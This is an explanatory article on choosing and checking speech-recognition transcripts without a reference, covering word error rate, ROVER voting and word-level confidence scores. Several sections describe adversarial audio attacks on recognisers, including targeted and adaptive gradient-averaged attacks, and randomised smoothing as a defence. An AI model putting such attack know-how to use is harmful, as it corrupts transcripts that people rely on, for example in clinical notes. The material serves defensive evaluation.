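# Choosing and trusting speech recognition transcripts without a reference

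## What a recogniser outputs, how errors are counted, and what is lost without a reference

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of speech into text by a computer program, the recogniser. Recognisers caption videos, take dictation, pass commands to voice assistants and draft notes of medical consultations. Developers measure their accuracy on test recordings that have a reference transcript, which is a text of what the speaker said that a person has written or checked. An error is any place where the recogniser's text differs from the reference. A recogniser in daily use has no reference transcript, since nobody would need the recogniser if the correct text already existed. Its errors therefore go unseen unless a reader notices them, whether they come from a noisy room or from someone deliberately tampering with the sound.

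Several families of methods try to choose and check transcripts without a reference. They can do so because a recogniser computes much more than the one transcript it displays.

### From audio to a list of candidate transcripts

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how Whisper, a family of recognisers from OpenAI, processes a recording. The program cuts the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond frames, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, so 30 seconds of audio give 3,000 frames. For each frame it computes the energy in 128 frequency bands on a logarithmic scale. Two layers then shorten the sequence to 1,500 positions, one for every 20 milliseconds, and a neural network called the encoder turns these into 1,500 vectors, each a list of numbers that represents the sound at one position in its context.

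A recogniser outputs text as tokens, which may be letters, pieces of words or whole words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. How it does this depends on its design, and *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) lists three designs as the most popular. A connectionist temporal classification (CTC) recogniser outputs one token or a special blank for every position in the audio, then merges repeated tokens and deletes the blanks. A transducer adds a second network whose input is the tokens output so far, so each new probability depends on the preceding text as well as the sound. An encoder-decoder, such as Whisper, outputs the text one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on the whole encoded recording and all the tokens before it.

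All three designs are in current use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a public comparison of recognisers. Its count of 27 March 2026 covers 78 entries for open models, with hybrids counted twice. Of these, 44 have a decoder that writes token by token, 26 use CTC and eight use transducers.

The choice of design affects what the probabilities mean. CTC assumes that, given the audio, each token is independent of the others. A CTC recogniser therefore learns no model of the language, and Jurafsky and Martin consider it essential to add one. An encoder-decoder does learn one from its training transcripts, which helps accuracy but can also make the output fluent where the audio gives it little support. In a page that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, Whisper's developers report noticing early on that the system tended to write plausible but almost always wrong guesses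 at speakers' names, because many of its training transcripts contained such names.

For an encoder-decoder, the probability of a whole text y₁ … yₙ given the audio X is the product of the token probabilities:

P(y₁ … yₙ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, X)

The simplest way to produce a text is to take the most probable token at every step. This can miss the most probable text, since a slightly less probable token may lead to much more probable ones later. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts instead of one. At each step, it extends each of them by every possible next token, multiplies the probabilities, and keeps the most probable few.

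Suppose the beam holds two texts that both begin with "turn". The next word is "the" with probability 0.55 or "heat" with probability 0.45. After "turn the", the best continuation is "heat" with probability 0.5, which gives 0.275 for "turn the heat". After "turn heat", the best continuation is "on" with probability 0.9, which gives 0.405 for "turn heat on". This second path is now ahead, but taking the best word at each step would have dropped it at the start. "Turn heat on" then ends with probability 0.8, which gives a final probability of 0.324. "Turn the heat" continues with "on" (0.95) and then ends (0.95), which gives about 0.248.

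The output is a ranked list of candidate transcripts, often called an n-best list. Much of the literature calls the candidates hypotheses. Each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one, so the raw product favours short texts, and recognisers commonly correct for length. One rule from Jurafsky and Martin divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters. In the example, this gives −0.094 for "turn heat on" and −0.087 for "turn the heat on", which reverses their order. A developer may also add a weighted score from a separate language model, which can change the order again. With CTC, many sequences of tokens and blanks collapse to the same text. The search adds up their probabilities because the single most probable sequence may not belong to the most probable text.

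So the correct transcript may be on the list but not at the top. The ranking depends partly on choices unrelated to the recording, such as the length rule.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of error is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the candidate with the reference transcript so that as few edits as possible turn one into the other, and counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). With N words in the reference,

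WER = (S + D + I) / N

Take the reference "turn the heat on" and the output "turn heat on now":

| Reference | turn | the | heat | on | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | turn | – | heat | on | now |
| Count | correct | deletion | correct | correct | insertion |

There is one deletion and one insertion in four words, so the WER is 2/4, or 50%. Pairing the words in order would give three substitutions, but WER uses the smallest possible error count. WER can exceed 100% because insertions add errors without increasing N. For example, a recogniser that turns the one-word answer "yes" into "yes I said so" has a WER of 300%.

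Before counting errors, evaluators normally put both texts into a common form. Srivastav and colleagues remove punctuation, capitals and filler words such as "um", and standardise spelling and numbers so that "zero" and "0" match. Evaluators also have to decide how to average. Corpus WER divides the total errors by the total words, whereas a mean over utterances gives a two-word command the same weight as a long sentence. If a recogniser gets a one-word utterance wrong and a nine-word utterance right, corpus WER is 10% and the mean over utterances is 50%.

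On the leaderboard's short English recordings, the best system in March 2026, Cohere Labs Transcribe, had an average WER of 5.42%, and Whisper large-v3 had 7.44%. WER varies widely between kinds of speech, so a user can infer rather little about a particular transcript from a product's average. Jurafsky and Martin give rough figures from 2023–24 that range from 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks to 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

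### Small changes in WER and large changes in meaning

WER gives every word the same weight. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "depart at fifteen" transcribed as "depart at fifty", where one substitution changes the departure time. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example, in which "there is some extra bleeding" becomes "there isn't some extra bleeding". That is one error in five words, a WER of 20%, and dropping the harmless word "some" would give the same WER.

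Ellis and colleagues had two clinicians rate 298 mistranscribed patient utterances by whether the error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. WER correlated poorly with the ratings, and so did the other existing metrics they tried, including ones built to compare meaning. The clinicians agreed on 79% of the items before they met to settle the rest, and most disagreements were between "no impact" and "minimal impact".

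The mismatch is milder outside medicine. In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) showed people a reference transcript of audiobook speech with two candidates and asked which candidate was better. When all the annotators of a pair agreed, their choice also had the lower WER in 75.47% of cases, the lowest share for any metric tested. For character error rate, which counts errors in characters instead of words, the share was 86.28%. So even with a reference, choosing the candidate with the lower WER goes against a unanimous human preference about one time in four.

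In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how transcription errors can affect clinical notes written from the transcripts. They used Whisper large-v3 to transcribe 272 recorded consultations with actors as patients, and had a language model turn each transcript into a structured note. They then mixed background noise into the same recordings and repeated both steps with the same note-writing model and settings. Steady ambient noise with about 1/32 of the speech's energy raised WER from 16.54% to 17.25%, while the share of unsafe notes about doubled, from 13.60% to 27.21%.

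The errors behind such figures are mostly short. In one example from the study, a patient's pain had been intense "for the last two hours", but the noisy transcript had "two days". In another, the patient did not see a circular rash, but the transcript omitted the negation. A third patient could climb three or four flights of stairs before feeling breathless, and the transcript changed the flights to steps.

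A note counted as "unsafe" here if another language model, GPT-5.2, graded it 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 5 against a list of facts that physicians had audited. A different judge might well have produced other percentages, but the same judge graded the clean and noisy versions of the same consultations, so the increase is better supported than either level alone. Under ambient noise, the urgency level assigned to the patient mostly stayed the same as on clean audio, while unsafe notes multiplied. Jiang and colleagues conclude that self-consistency does not imply correctness, which bears on every method that trusts a stable output.

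Better measures than WER exist or are being developed. Lu and colleagues trained a small model to score how far an error distorts the situation the speaker describes. Ellis and colleagues tuned a language model to reproduce the clinicians' ratings, which it did with 90% accuracy on their test. Both measures need the reference transcript, so they improve evaluation in the laboratory but are of no direct use to someone who has only the recording.

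### Benign and adversarial perturbations

A perturbation is any change to the audio. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) presents a test collection that covers the main kinds. The collection also tests accents and distant microphones, which are conditions of the recording rather than changes made to it. Benign perturbations, such as background noise, echo, filtering, and changes of speed or pitch, are not designed to cause errors. An adversarial perturbation is one that an attacker computes to change the recogniser's output, and that human listeners either don't notice or disregard.

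The usual measure of size is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the speech x with the energy of the perturbation δ, in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀ (‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²)

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared sample values. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the energy of the perturbation, at 15 dB (the level in the consultations above) about 32 times, and at 20 dB a hundred times. Studies compute the SNR over different stretches of audio. Jiang and colleagues left out the silent parts, and other researchers use only the seconds that the perturbation covers, so SNRs from different studies are only roughly comparable.

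SNR measures how strong a perturbation is, but not how much it harms recognition. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on live speech, compares an attack with white noise of the same duration and SNR on wav2vec 2.0, a CTC recogniser. At 20 dB SNR, the attack raised corpus WER from 2.05% to 35.63%, while white noise left it within 0.2% of its clean value. That was the strongest of twelve attack settings, and the weakest gave 11.32%. The researchers added the perturbations to audiobook recordings digitally and did not play them through the air. Perturbations made for a CTC recogniser had little effect on Whisper-small, whose WER stayed within about 1.5 points of its clean value of 4%. The wav2vec 2.0 result therefore shows how much a faint, well-designed perturbation can harm one recogniser, but does not predict the harm to others.

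A developer learns little about a recogniser's vulnerability to attack by testing it in ordinary noise, such as traffic or cafeteria noise. Among the larger English recognisers that Shah and colleagues compared, Whisper large-v2 held up best on average under non-adversarial conditions, and the large wav2vec 2.0 model held up worst. But under attacks computed separately for each recording and model, wav2vec 2.0 had the smallest rise in WER, at 31.1 percentage points, while Whisper's WER rose by 53.6 points.

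### Working from the audio alone

Without a reference transcript, none of the terms in the WER formula can be computed, since S, D, I and N all depend on it. A reference-free method has to work from the recording, the token probabilities, the list of candidates, and any further outputs, such as those from a second recogniser. It has to choose a transcript, mark the doubtful words in it, and decide whether the result is fit to use or should go to a person.

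Most such methods attach a confidence to each word or transcript, a number meant to be higher when the text is more likely to be right. To find out whether it is any good, researchers go back to recordings that do have a reference. They compute the confidence without it, then bring the reference out and see whether the utterances with low confidence are the ones with high WER. The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It replaces the values on each side by their ranks and measures how well the two orders agree. Here are five utterances, ranked from the lowest value (1) to the highest (5):

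| Utterance | Confidence | Rank | WER | Rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 0.95 | 4 | 0.10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.90 | 3 | 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.80 | 2 | 0.20 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| E | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 5 | −4 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 38. With n utterances and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 38) / (5 × 24) = −0.9

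A value of −1 would mean that WER rises at every step down in confidence. Only B and C break this pattern, because B has both the higher confidence and the higher WER. A value near 0 would mean that confidence is useless for sorting good transcripts from bad, and a value near +1 would mean that the worst transcripts get the highest confidence.

The sign of the correlation often causes confusion. A useful confidence score has a correlation with WER near −1, so a change in ρ from −0.60 to −0.75 is an improvement. Some researchers instead correlate WER with uncertainty, or confidence with accuracy, in which case the best value is +1.

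Spearman correlation also does not reflect the size of the numbers. Halving every confidence in the table would leave ρ at −0.9, even though 0.49 is too low for a perfect transcript. Calibration is a separate property that measures how well the stated confidences match the observed share of correct words. A score can have a strong rank correlation without being well calibrated, and vice versa.

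## Producing several candidate transcripts and voting on each word

Comparing several transcripts of the same recording shows which words are doubtful, which a single transcript can't do. Errors are more likely where the transcripts differ, and a vote on each disputed word may pick out the right one. How much voting helps depends on where the candidates come from, because candidates that share an error will agree on the wrong word.

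### Three sources of candidates

Taking candidates from the beam-search list requires the least extra computation, because the recogniser has already produced the list. The candidates differ where the model gave two continuations similar probabilities. Always choosing the top candidate can give a much less accurate transcript than choosing the best one on the list. In *Read What You Hear*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 with a beam of 60 and kept the five best distinct texts. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, the top candidates had a WER of 15.02%. Choosing the best of the five for every utterance would have reduced the WER to 10.51%, but doing so requires a reference transcript.

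Beam search can also return near-copies of one text. In *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, Novosad (2026) notes that the top candidates of a confident CTC model may differ in only a few tokens, so he sampled candidates at random from a wider search. The model's ordinary output had a WER of 6.02%, compared with 4.44% for the best of 16 sampled candidates and 3.53% for the best of 128. He tried eleven ways of choosing among the 16 using only the model's own probabilities and acoustic features, but none gave a significant improvement. Because all the candidates come from one network processing one recording, they can all contain the same error.

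The defender can also produce candidate transcripts by adding fresh random noise to the received audio several times and transcribing each copy. A word that changes from copy to copy depends on fine details of the waveform that faint noise can mask. An adversarial perturbation may depend on such details, but so may a softly spoken word, so disagreement does not prove an attack. Each copy requires one run of the recogniser, and the added noise causes errors of its own. The copies also share the recogniser's weaknesses and any flaws in the received audio, so a surname that the recogniser has never learned to spell, or a word drowned out by a slamming door, will probably be wrong in every transcript.

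Recognisers that differ in design and training data can correct one another's errors. Fiscus (1997), in *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates*, compared two systems with almost equal WERs, 44.9% and 45.1%. Among 5,919 stretches of speech with errors, he found 738 where only one system was wrong and 755 where only the other was. Combining systems takes more computation because every system must be run. In *Sommelier* (2026), a pipeline for preparing speech data, combining Whisper with two NVIDIA recognisers took about three times as long as running Whisper alone.

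Even unrelated recognisers share many errors, particularly on rare words. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested three recognisers from different families on human recordings of audiobooks. Each missed between 30% and 33% of the very rare words, those occurring less than about once in three million words. If the misses had been independent, all three systems would have missed the same word about 3% of the time, but they did so 21.6% of the time. On a second collection with more names and numbers, the figure was 41.7%, though this is based on only 60 words. Some of these shared misses may be due to unclear speech, or to unusual spellings that all three systems standardise. All three missed 0.5% of common words in the first collection and 1.3% in the second. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares eleven recognisers on the same audio and also reports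 errors common to all of them, for example on Saudi and Emirati Arabic.

### Aligning the candidates and counting votes

Fiscus, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, called his voting program ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction). It aligns the candidate transcripts into slots and then chooses a winner in each slot.

Fiscus aligned the candidates one at a time, using the same kind of smallest-edit alignment that evaluators use for WER. The first candidate supplies the initial slots. The program aligns the second candidate with it and handles each position by one of four rules:

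- If the words match, the existing word gets another vote.
- If they differ, the new word joins the slot as a competitor.
- If the new candidate has no word there, an empty word joins the slot.
- If the new candidate has an extra word, the program opens a new slot for it and enters an empty word for every candidate already aligned.

The program then aligns the third candidate with the combined slots, and does the same for each remaining candidate. Aligning all the candidates jointly and exactly would need a search with one dimension per candidate, which soon becomes too large. Adding them one at a time is an approximation, and the result can depend on their order.

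Suppose five candidates for one command are "turn the heat on" (twice), "turn the heater on", "turn heat on" and "turn the beat on". They align as follows:

| Candidate | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | turn | the | heat | on |
| B | turn | the | heat | on |
| C | turn | the | heater | on |
| D | turn | (empty) | heat | on |
| E | turn | the | beat | on |
| Winner | turn, 5 of 5 | the, 4 of 5 | heat, 3 of 5 | on, 5 of 5 |

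The result is "turn the heat on". "The" gets four votes and the empty word gets one, while "heat" gets three votes and "heater" and "beat" get one each. Only two of the five candidates match the full sentence. Candidate D contributed a vote for "heat" even though it had dropped "the", so a candidate with an error in one slot can still help in another.

Voting can produce a sentence that was not among the candidates. If the candidates are "burn the heat on", "turn heat on" and "turn the beat on", each has one error in a different position, so the vote outputs "turn the heat on". This is how ROVER can have a lower WER than every system it combines.

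Word-by-word voting can also produce a sentence that makes no sense. Suppose two candidates are "turn a heater on" and the other three are "turn the heaters on", "turn two heaters on" and "turn some heaters on". "A" wins its slot with two votes because the other three candidates each have a different word there, and "heaters" wins the next slot by 3 to 2. The output is "turn a heaters on". Fiscus's program chooses the word for each slot without using the neighbouring words. Methods that choose one whole candidate avoid such mixtures but keep all of that candidate's errors.

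### Weighting votes by confidence

Counting votes often leaves a tie. With three systems, Fiscus had to break 5,320 ties arbitrarily in a set of roughly 30,000 words. He therefore tried a score that mixes the vote count with the confidence that each system attached to its words:

score(w) = α × (votes for w / number of candidates) + (1 − α) × C(w)

C(w) is the average or the maximum confidence of the systems that proposed the word w, and α sets the balance between votes and confidence. At α = 1, only votes count. Fiscus chose α by trying a grid of values on recordings with reference transcripts. For average confidence, the best value was 0.2, which gives confidence four times the weight of the vote share.

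At that setting, confidence can override a clear majority, which helps only if the confidence scores are reliable. If the three votes for "heat" have an average confidence of 0.5, "heat" scores 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52. A single vote for "beat" with confidence 0.95 scores 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.80 and wins.

A recogniser gives no confidence for a word it did not output, so Fiscus assigned the empty word a fixed confidence, also chosen on the training recordings. For voting by average confidence, this value was 0.8. In slot 2 the single empty word would then score 0.68, and "the" would lose despite its four votes if its average confidence were below 0.65. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) reports a related failure. When the developers combined their two strongest recognisers, the vote went wrong on a handful of 500 test clips because one system output words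 where the other had correctly output nothing. With two voters every disagreement is a tie, and the program settled ties by confidence. The developers fixed these errors by suppressing all output whenever the stronger system detected silence, a rule they found only after seeing the failures.

For three systems from 1996, the best single system had a WER of 44.5%. A plain vote lowered it to 43.5%, and weighting by average confidence lowered it to 40.7%. For five systems from 1997, the plain vote lowered WER from the best single system's 44.9% to 39.7%, and average confidence lowered it by only another 0.2 points. Fiscus suspected that the settings tuned on the earlier recordings did not suit the later ones. With five voters, there are probably also fewer ties for confidence to settle.

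### Voting across recognisers in 2026

ROVER is still in use. *TID System for Speech-COSER Challenge 2026* (López and Luque, 2026) describes an entry to a competition on interviews with elderly speakers from rural Spain, whose speech is spontaneous, dialectal and full of interruptions. López and Luque adapted six pretrained models to this speech and used two versions of one of them, which gave seven voters. All seven transcribed the same windows of up to 25 seconds. The transcripts were then aligned to a pivot, the output of the best single system, instead of being merged in sequence. The majority word won each slot, and the pivot's word won ties. A separate vote on capitals and punctuation improved the score by 0.48 points, because the competition counted mistakes in them.

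On the organisers' test, the best single system had a WER of 38.22%, and voting among seven models reduced it to 36.25%. Without capitals and punctuation, voting reduced the WER from 24.06% to 22.17%. Running seven models instead of one therefore reduced the WER by 5% to 8% in relative terms, but still left more than one word in five wrong.

López and Luque found that diversity among the voters mattered more than their individual accuracy, and that voters up to ten points worse than the best system still helped. SeamlessM4T-v2 had the worst WER of the six models before adaptation, yet adding it brought one of the larger improvements. López and Luque also recommend an odd number of voters to reduce ties. In the official results, adding the fifth and seventh voters lowered WER by 0.44 and 0.46 points, while adding the sixth lowered it by only 0.17. This fits the advice, although the voters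 also differed in quality.

Voting helps little when the recognisers are closely related. *Itgan at NADI 2026 shared task* (2026), an entry to a competition on Arabic dialects, combined three variants of one Whisper model. The vote changed 63 of 2,123 utterances and lowered WER by 0.06 points, a difference the paper treats as noise. By contrast, *Beyond Encoder Fusion* (2026) combined three recognisers built on different encoders, and WER on the harder part of LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, fell from 9.55% to 7.88%.

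Voting can produce a worse transcript than the best single system when weak systems outnumber a strong one. Li and colleagues used ROVER to combine transcripts from two sizes of Whisper, Qwen2.5-Omni (a general audio and language model) and an NVIDIA recogniser. Voting was more accurate than the best single system on three of eight test sets and less accurate on five. On Switchboard, the NVIDIA system alone had a WER of 5.16%, the other three had between 12.57% and 14.53%, and voting gave 10.36%. When the researchers added noise as strong as the speech (0 dB SNR), voting was worse than the best single system on all eight sets.

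The two studies are compatible because López and Luque's voters had been adapted to the same speech and had WERs of 40% to 50% on the internal test, whereas on Switchboard the weaker three systems made more than twice as many errors as the best. Comparing voting with the best single system is also somewhat unfair to voting, since Li and colleagues needed references to know which system was best on each set. Without references, a user can come close to that choice only by testing the systems on similar speech beforehand.

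### Voting over noisy copies as a defence against attack

Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, used ROVER on perturbed copies from a single recogniser. They adapted randomised smoothing, a defence designed for classifiers, which are programs that assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier f by

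g(x) = the class k with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = k), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The defender adds Gaussian noise ε of standard deviation σ to the input x many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most frequent answer. If an attacker's perturbation δ is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of x and of x + δ have almost the same distribution, so the most frequent answer is unlikely to change.

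A transcript, however, can be any sequence of words rather than one of a few classes. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts, so no whole sentence could win a majority. Voting on each word avoids this. They describe their method as the first complete version of randomised smoothing for speech recognition, with noise, training, voting and a test against attackers who know the defence. Other researchers had tried parts of it in 2020 and 2021, including one group that added noise but transcribed only one copy.

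Olivier and Raj tested DeepSpeech2, a CTC recogniser, and an encoder-decoder built on the Transformer, the network design that Whisper also uses. The noise had a σ of 0.01 or 0.02, which they equate with an SNR of about 10–14 dB or 7–11 dB for most utterances. (One passage prints 0.1 and 0.2, but the results use the smaller figures.) Since noise alone ruined many transcripts, they tried two remedies. One was speech enhancement, a filter that estimates the noise and removes part of it before recognition. The other was to train DeepSpeech2 further on noisy speech. WERs on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings, without any attack, were as follows:

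| System | No added noise | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2, one copy | 9.7% | 27% | 63% |
| DeepSpeech2, vote over 16 copies | – | 20% | 50% |
| DeepSpeech2 with filter, vote over 16 | – | 14% | 26% |
| DeepSpeech2 trained on noise, one copy | – | 11% | 16% |
| DeepSpeech2 trained on noise, vote over 16 | – | 9% | 12% |
| Transformer, one copy | 5.7% | 12% | 35% |
| Transformer with filter, vote over 16 | – | 8.1% | 15% |

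With extra training, the defence reduced DeepSpeech2's accuracy on clean speech little or not at all. Without that training, accuracy fell much more, and the Transformer's WER rose from 5.7% to 8.1% or 15%. A majority vote on whole transcripts did not help, even with 100 copies. Weighting the votes by DeepSpeech2's confidences worked no better than counting them.

The attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker knew the model's weights and the defence. Attack programs use gradients, which indicate how to change each audio sample to make the output worse. Random noise makes a single gradient unreliable, so the researchers averaged gradients over 16 noisy passes. At 35 dB SNR, the defended model's WER was 34% under the adaptive attack, compared with 29% under an attack without averaging.

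One attack tried to cause as many errors as possible within a fixed perturbation size. These are the results for the first 100 test utterances, with σ = 0.02 for the defended systems:

| DeepSpeech2 | No attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise and training, one copy | 19% | 35% | 46% | 64% | 77% |
| Noise and training, vote over 16 | 14% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 77% |

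The defence roughly halved WER under the fainter attacks. Almost all of that protection came from the noise and the training, since the vote changed WER under attack by at most four points. The vote mainly helped on unattacked speech, where it lowered WER from 19% to 14%.

In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence. Olivier and Raj increased the perturbation until the attack largely succeeded. This happened at 27 dB against undefended DeepSpeech2 and at 8 dB against the trained defence with σ = 0.02, where the perturbation had about 80 times the energy and was clearly audible. They summarise the defence as withstanding all attacks with inaudible noise, which is fair for targeted attacks but too generous for untargeted ones, because a WER of 46% at 30 dB makes a transcript unusable. They also proved that a limited guarantee is possible in principle,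 but computing it would take thousands of copies of each recording.

### Whisper and other later recognisers

The same researchers soon tested the idea on Whisper in *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022). An attack at 35 dB SNR raised the WER of the multilingual base model, one of the smaller versions, from 3.4% to 90.3%. Smoothing with σ = 0.02 lowered it to 35.6% but raised WER on clean speech to 9.6%. The researchers do not state how many copies, if any, they voted over, so the study tests the added noise more than the vote. They had not trained Whisper further on such noise, and they expected larger versions to do better. Larger versions do tolerate noise better. With white noise as strong as the speech, the largest had a WER of 32.6%, compared with 77.9% for the base model.

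The enhancement step looks more doubtful now than it did in 2021. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) applied MetricGAN+, a common neural enhancement program, to 500 mock medical consultations before passing them to four modern recognisers. Enhancement raised WER in all 40 combinations of recogniser and noise condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 points, not counting differences in how numbers and units are written. The study comes from a health company that makes one of the four recognisers, and it covers only MetricGAN+, not the older filter that Olivier and Raj used. The results are still a good reason to measure how enhancement affects the recogniser in question before adding enhancement to a defence.

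### How much noise and how many copies

If the added noise is too faint, all the copies give the same transcript, including any text that an attacker has planted, so their agreement doesn't show that the transcript is correct. The noise has to be strong enough to mask the attacker's perturbation, but if it is too strong, it also masks the speech, and the copies disagree about words that the recogniser would otherwise have got right.

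Voting can make a transcript worse when each copy is more likely to get a word wrong than right. Suppose that each of 15 copies has the same chance of getting a word right, independently of the others, and that the word needs eight votes. If that chance is 70%, the vote is right 95% of the time, but if it is 40%, the vote is right only 21% of the time.

Errors in real copies are far from independent. One noisy copy through the original DeepSpeech2 at σ = 0.01 had a WER of 27%. If every word had been wrong with that probability, independently in each copy, a vote over 15 copies would have left about 3% of words wrong. Olivier and Raj got a WER of 20% with 16 copies. Some words are wrong in most copies, so adding more copies doesn't correct them.

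This also limits the benefit of adding copies. At σ = 0.01, eight copies gave a WER of 21%, while 16 and 32 both gave 20%. ROVER's computing time grew faster than the number of copies, and Olivier and Raj found more than 50 impractical. The public version of ROVER does not accept more than 50 by default. They settled on 16, which a graphics processor could usually transcribe in one batch. Aligning every copy to a single pivot, as López and Luque did with their seven systems, should take time proportional to the number of copies, so the limit of 50 probably comes from how ROVER merges candidates, not from voting in general.

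Adding more noise does not always improve protection. For Whisper base under the 35 dB attack, Olivier and Raj found that raising σ from 0.02 to 0.03 slightly increased WER to 37.6% and about doubled it on clean speech to 18.9%. For DeepSpeech2, raising σ from 0.01 to 0.02 did not help against faint untargeted attacks, but it forced a targeted attacker to use a much louder perturbation (8 dB instead of 14 dB).

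The right noise level also differs between recognisers. With Gaussian noise of amplitude 0.017, Chondhekar and colleagues measured an error rate of 16.19% for Whisper large-v3 on their consultations, whereas the original DeepSpeech2 had an error rate of 63% on audiobooks at a similar level. The recordings and counting rules differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a level suited to DeepSpeech2 may be needlessly low for Whisper. A developer can find a workable level by raising σ on recordings that have references and stopping before the voted transcript of clean speech becomes unacceptably worse.

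## Estimating confidence in individual words

A word's share of the votes across several transcripts is one measure of confidence. Token probabilities from a single run provide another with much less computation, but they need processing before a user can rely on them, because they often belong to pieces of words and tend to be too high.

### Highest probability and entropy

A recogniser's network first gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

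pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V))

The simplest confidence measure, often called softmax confidence, is the probability the recogniser assigned to the token it output. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the recogniser outputs the first, the confidence is 0.7.

This number does not depend on how the other tokens share the remaining 0.3. Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

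H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_V ln p_V)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln V, when all tokens are equally probable. Therefore, 1 − H / ln V is a score between 0 and 1. In the example, H is 0.802 and ln 3 is 1.099, so the score is 0.27. If the second token had all of the remaining 0.3, the highest probability would still be 0.70, but the entropy score would rise to 0.44 because the remaining probability would no longer be split between two tokens.

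An entropy score of 0.27 does not mean a 27% chance of being right. The score also depends on the size of the vocabulary. With the same three probabilities and 1,021 more tokens at zero, it would be 0.88, so in a large vocabulary most scores are close to 1. In *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, Laptev and Ginsburg (2022) spread the scores out with an exponential formula, (e^(−H) − 1/V) / (1 − 1/V), which gives 0.45 in the larger vocabulary.

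They also replaced ordinary entropy with Tsallis entropy, (Σ pₖ^α − 1) / (1 − α), and got the best results with α = 1/3. Raising probabilities to the power 1/3 gives small ones more weight (0.001 becomes 0.1, while 0.7 becomes only 0.89), so a token with many unlikely alternatives gets a lower confidence score.

Laptev and Ginsburg compared the scores by how well low confidence picked out wrong words, measured as the area under a precision-recall curve. The area is 100% if every wrong word scores below every right one. For a CTC recogniser on the harder part of LibriSpeech, it was 32.4% when the confidence score was the highest probability and 47.0% when it was Tsallis entropy. They also fed the recognisers pure noise, where every word in the output is an error. The entropy scores could filter out up to 40% of these invented words while also removing 5% of the correct words in ordinary speech.

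*An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition* (Oneață, Caranica and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary entropy with the highest probability, using a Transformer recogniser on four collections of speech. The highest probability detected errors better on three of them, and the two scores were about equal on the fourth.

### Combining the pieces of a word

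Suppose a recogniser outputs "thermostat" as three tokens with confidences of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.98. There are three common ways to turn these into a single score for the word:

| Rule | Calculation | Word score |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.99 × 0.60 × 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Minimum | the lowest of the three | 0.60 |
| Mean | (0.99 + 0.60 + 0.98) / 3 | 0.86 |

If a person checks every word below 0.8, the mean lets this one through.

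The product of a word's token scores is the probability that the recogniser assigned to the whole sequence of tokens. It falls with every additional token, so a word of eight tokens at 0.95 each scores only 0.66. This penalty is partly justified, since longer words are wrong more often. In Laptev and Ginsburg's CTC recogniser, the error rate on clean audiobooks rose from 1.1% for words of one or two tokens to 5.5% for words of more than six. The minimum doesn't penalise length, and it reflects that one wrong token makes the whole word wrong. The mean also corrects for length, but if the token scores are well calibrated, it estimates the share of the word's tokens that are right, and a word with two correct tokens out of three is still wrong.

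Oneață and colleagues found that the product and the minimum both detected errors significantly better than the mean and did not differ significantly from each other. They added logarithms, which ranks words the same way as multiplying probabilities. Laptev and Ginsburg found that the product worked best when the confidence measure was the highest probability, and they recommend the minimum when it is Tsallis entropy.

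A token's score can be high even when the word is wrong, and no rule of this kind can correct that. *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence with Deletion Prediction* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "good morning" transcribed as "go morning". The reference splits "good" into the tokens "go" and "od", but the output has only "go". Token by token, "go" is correct and "od" is missing, so a score trained on tokens should be high for "go". Training the score on whole words avoids this problem.

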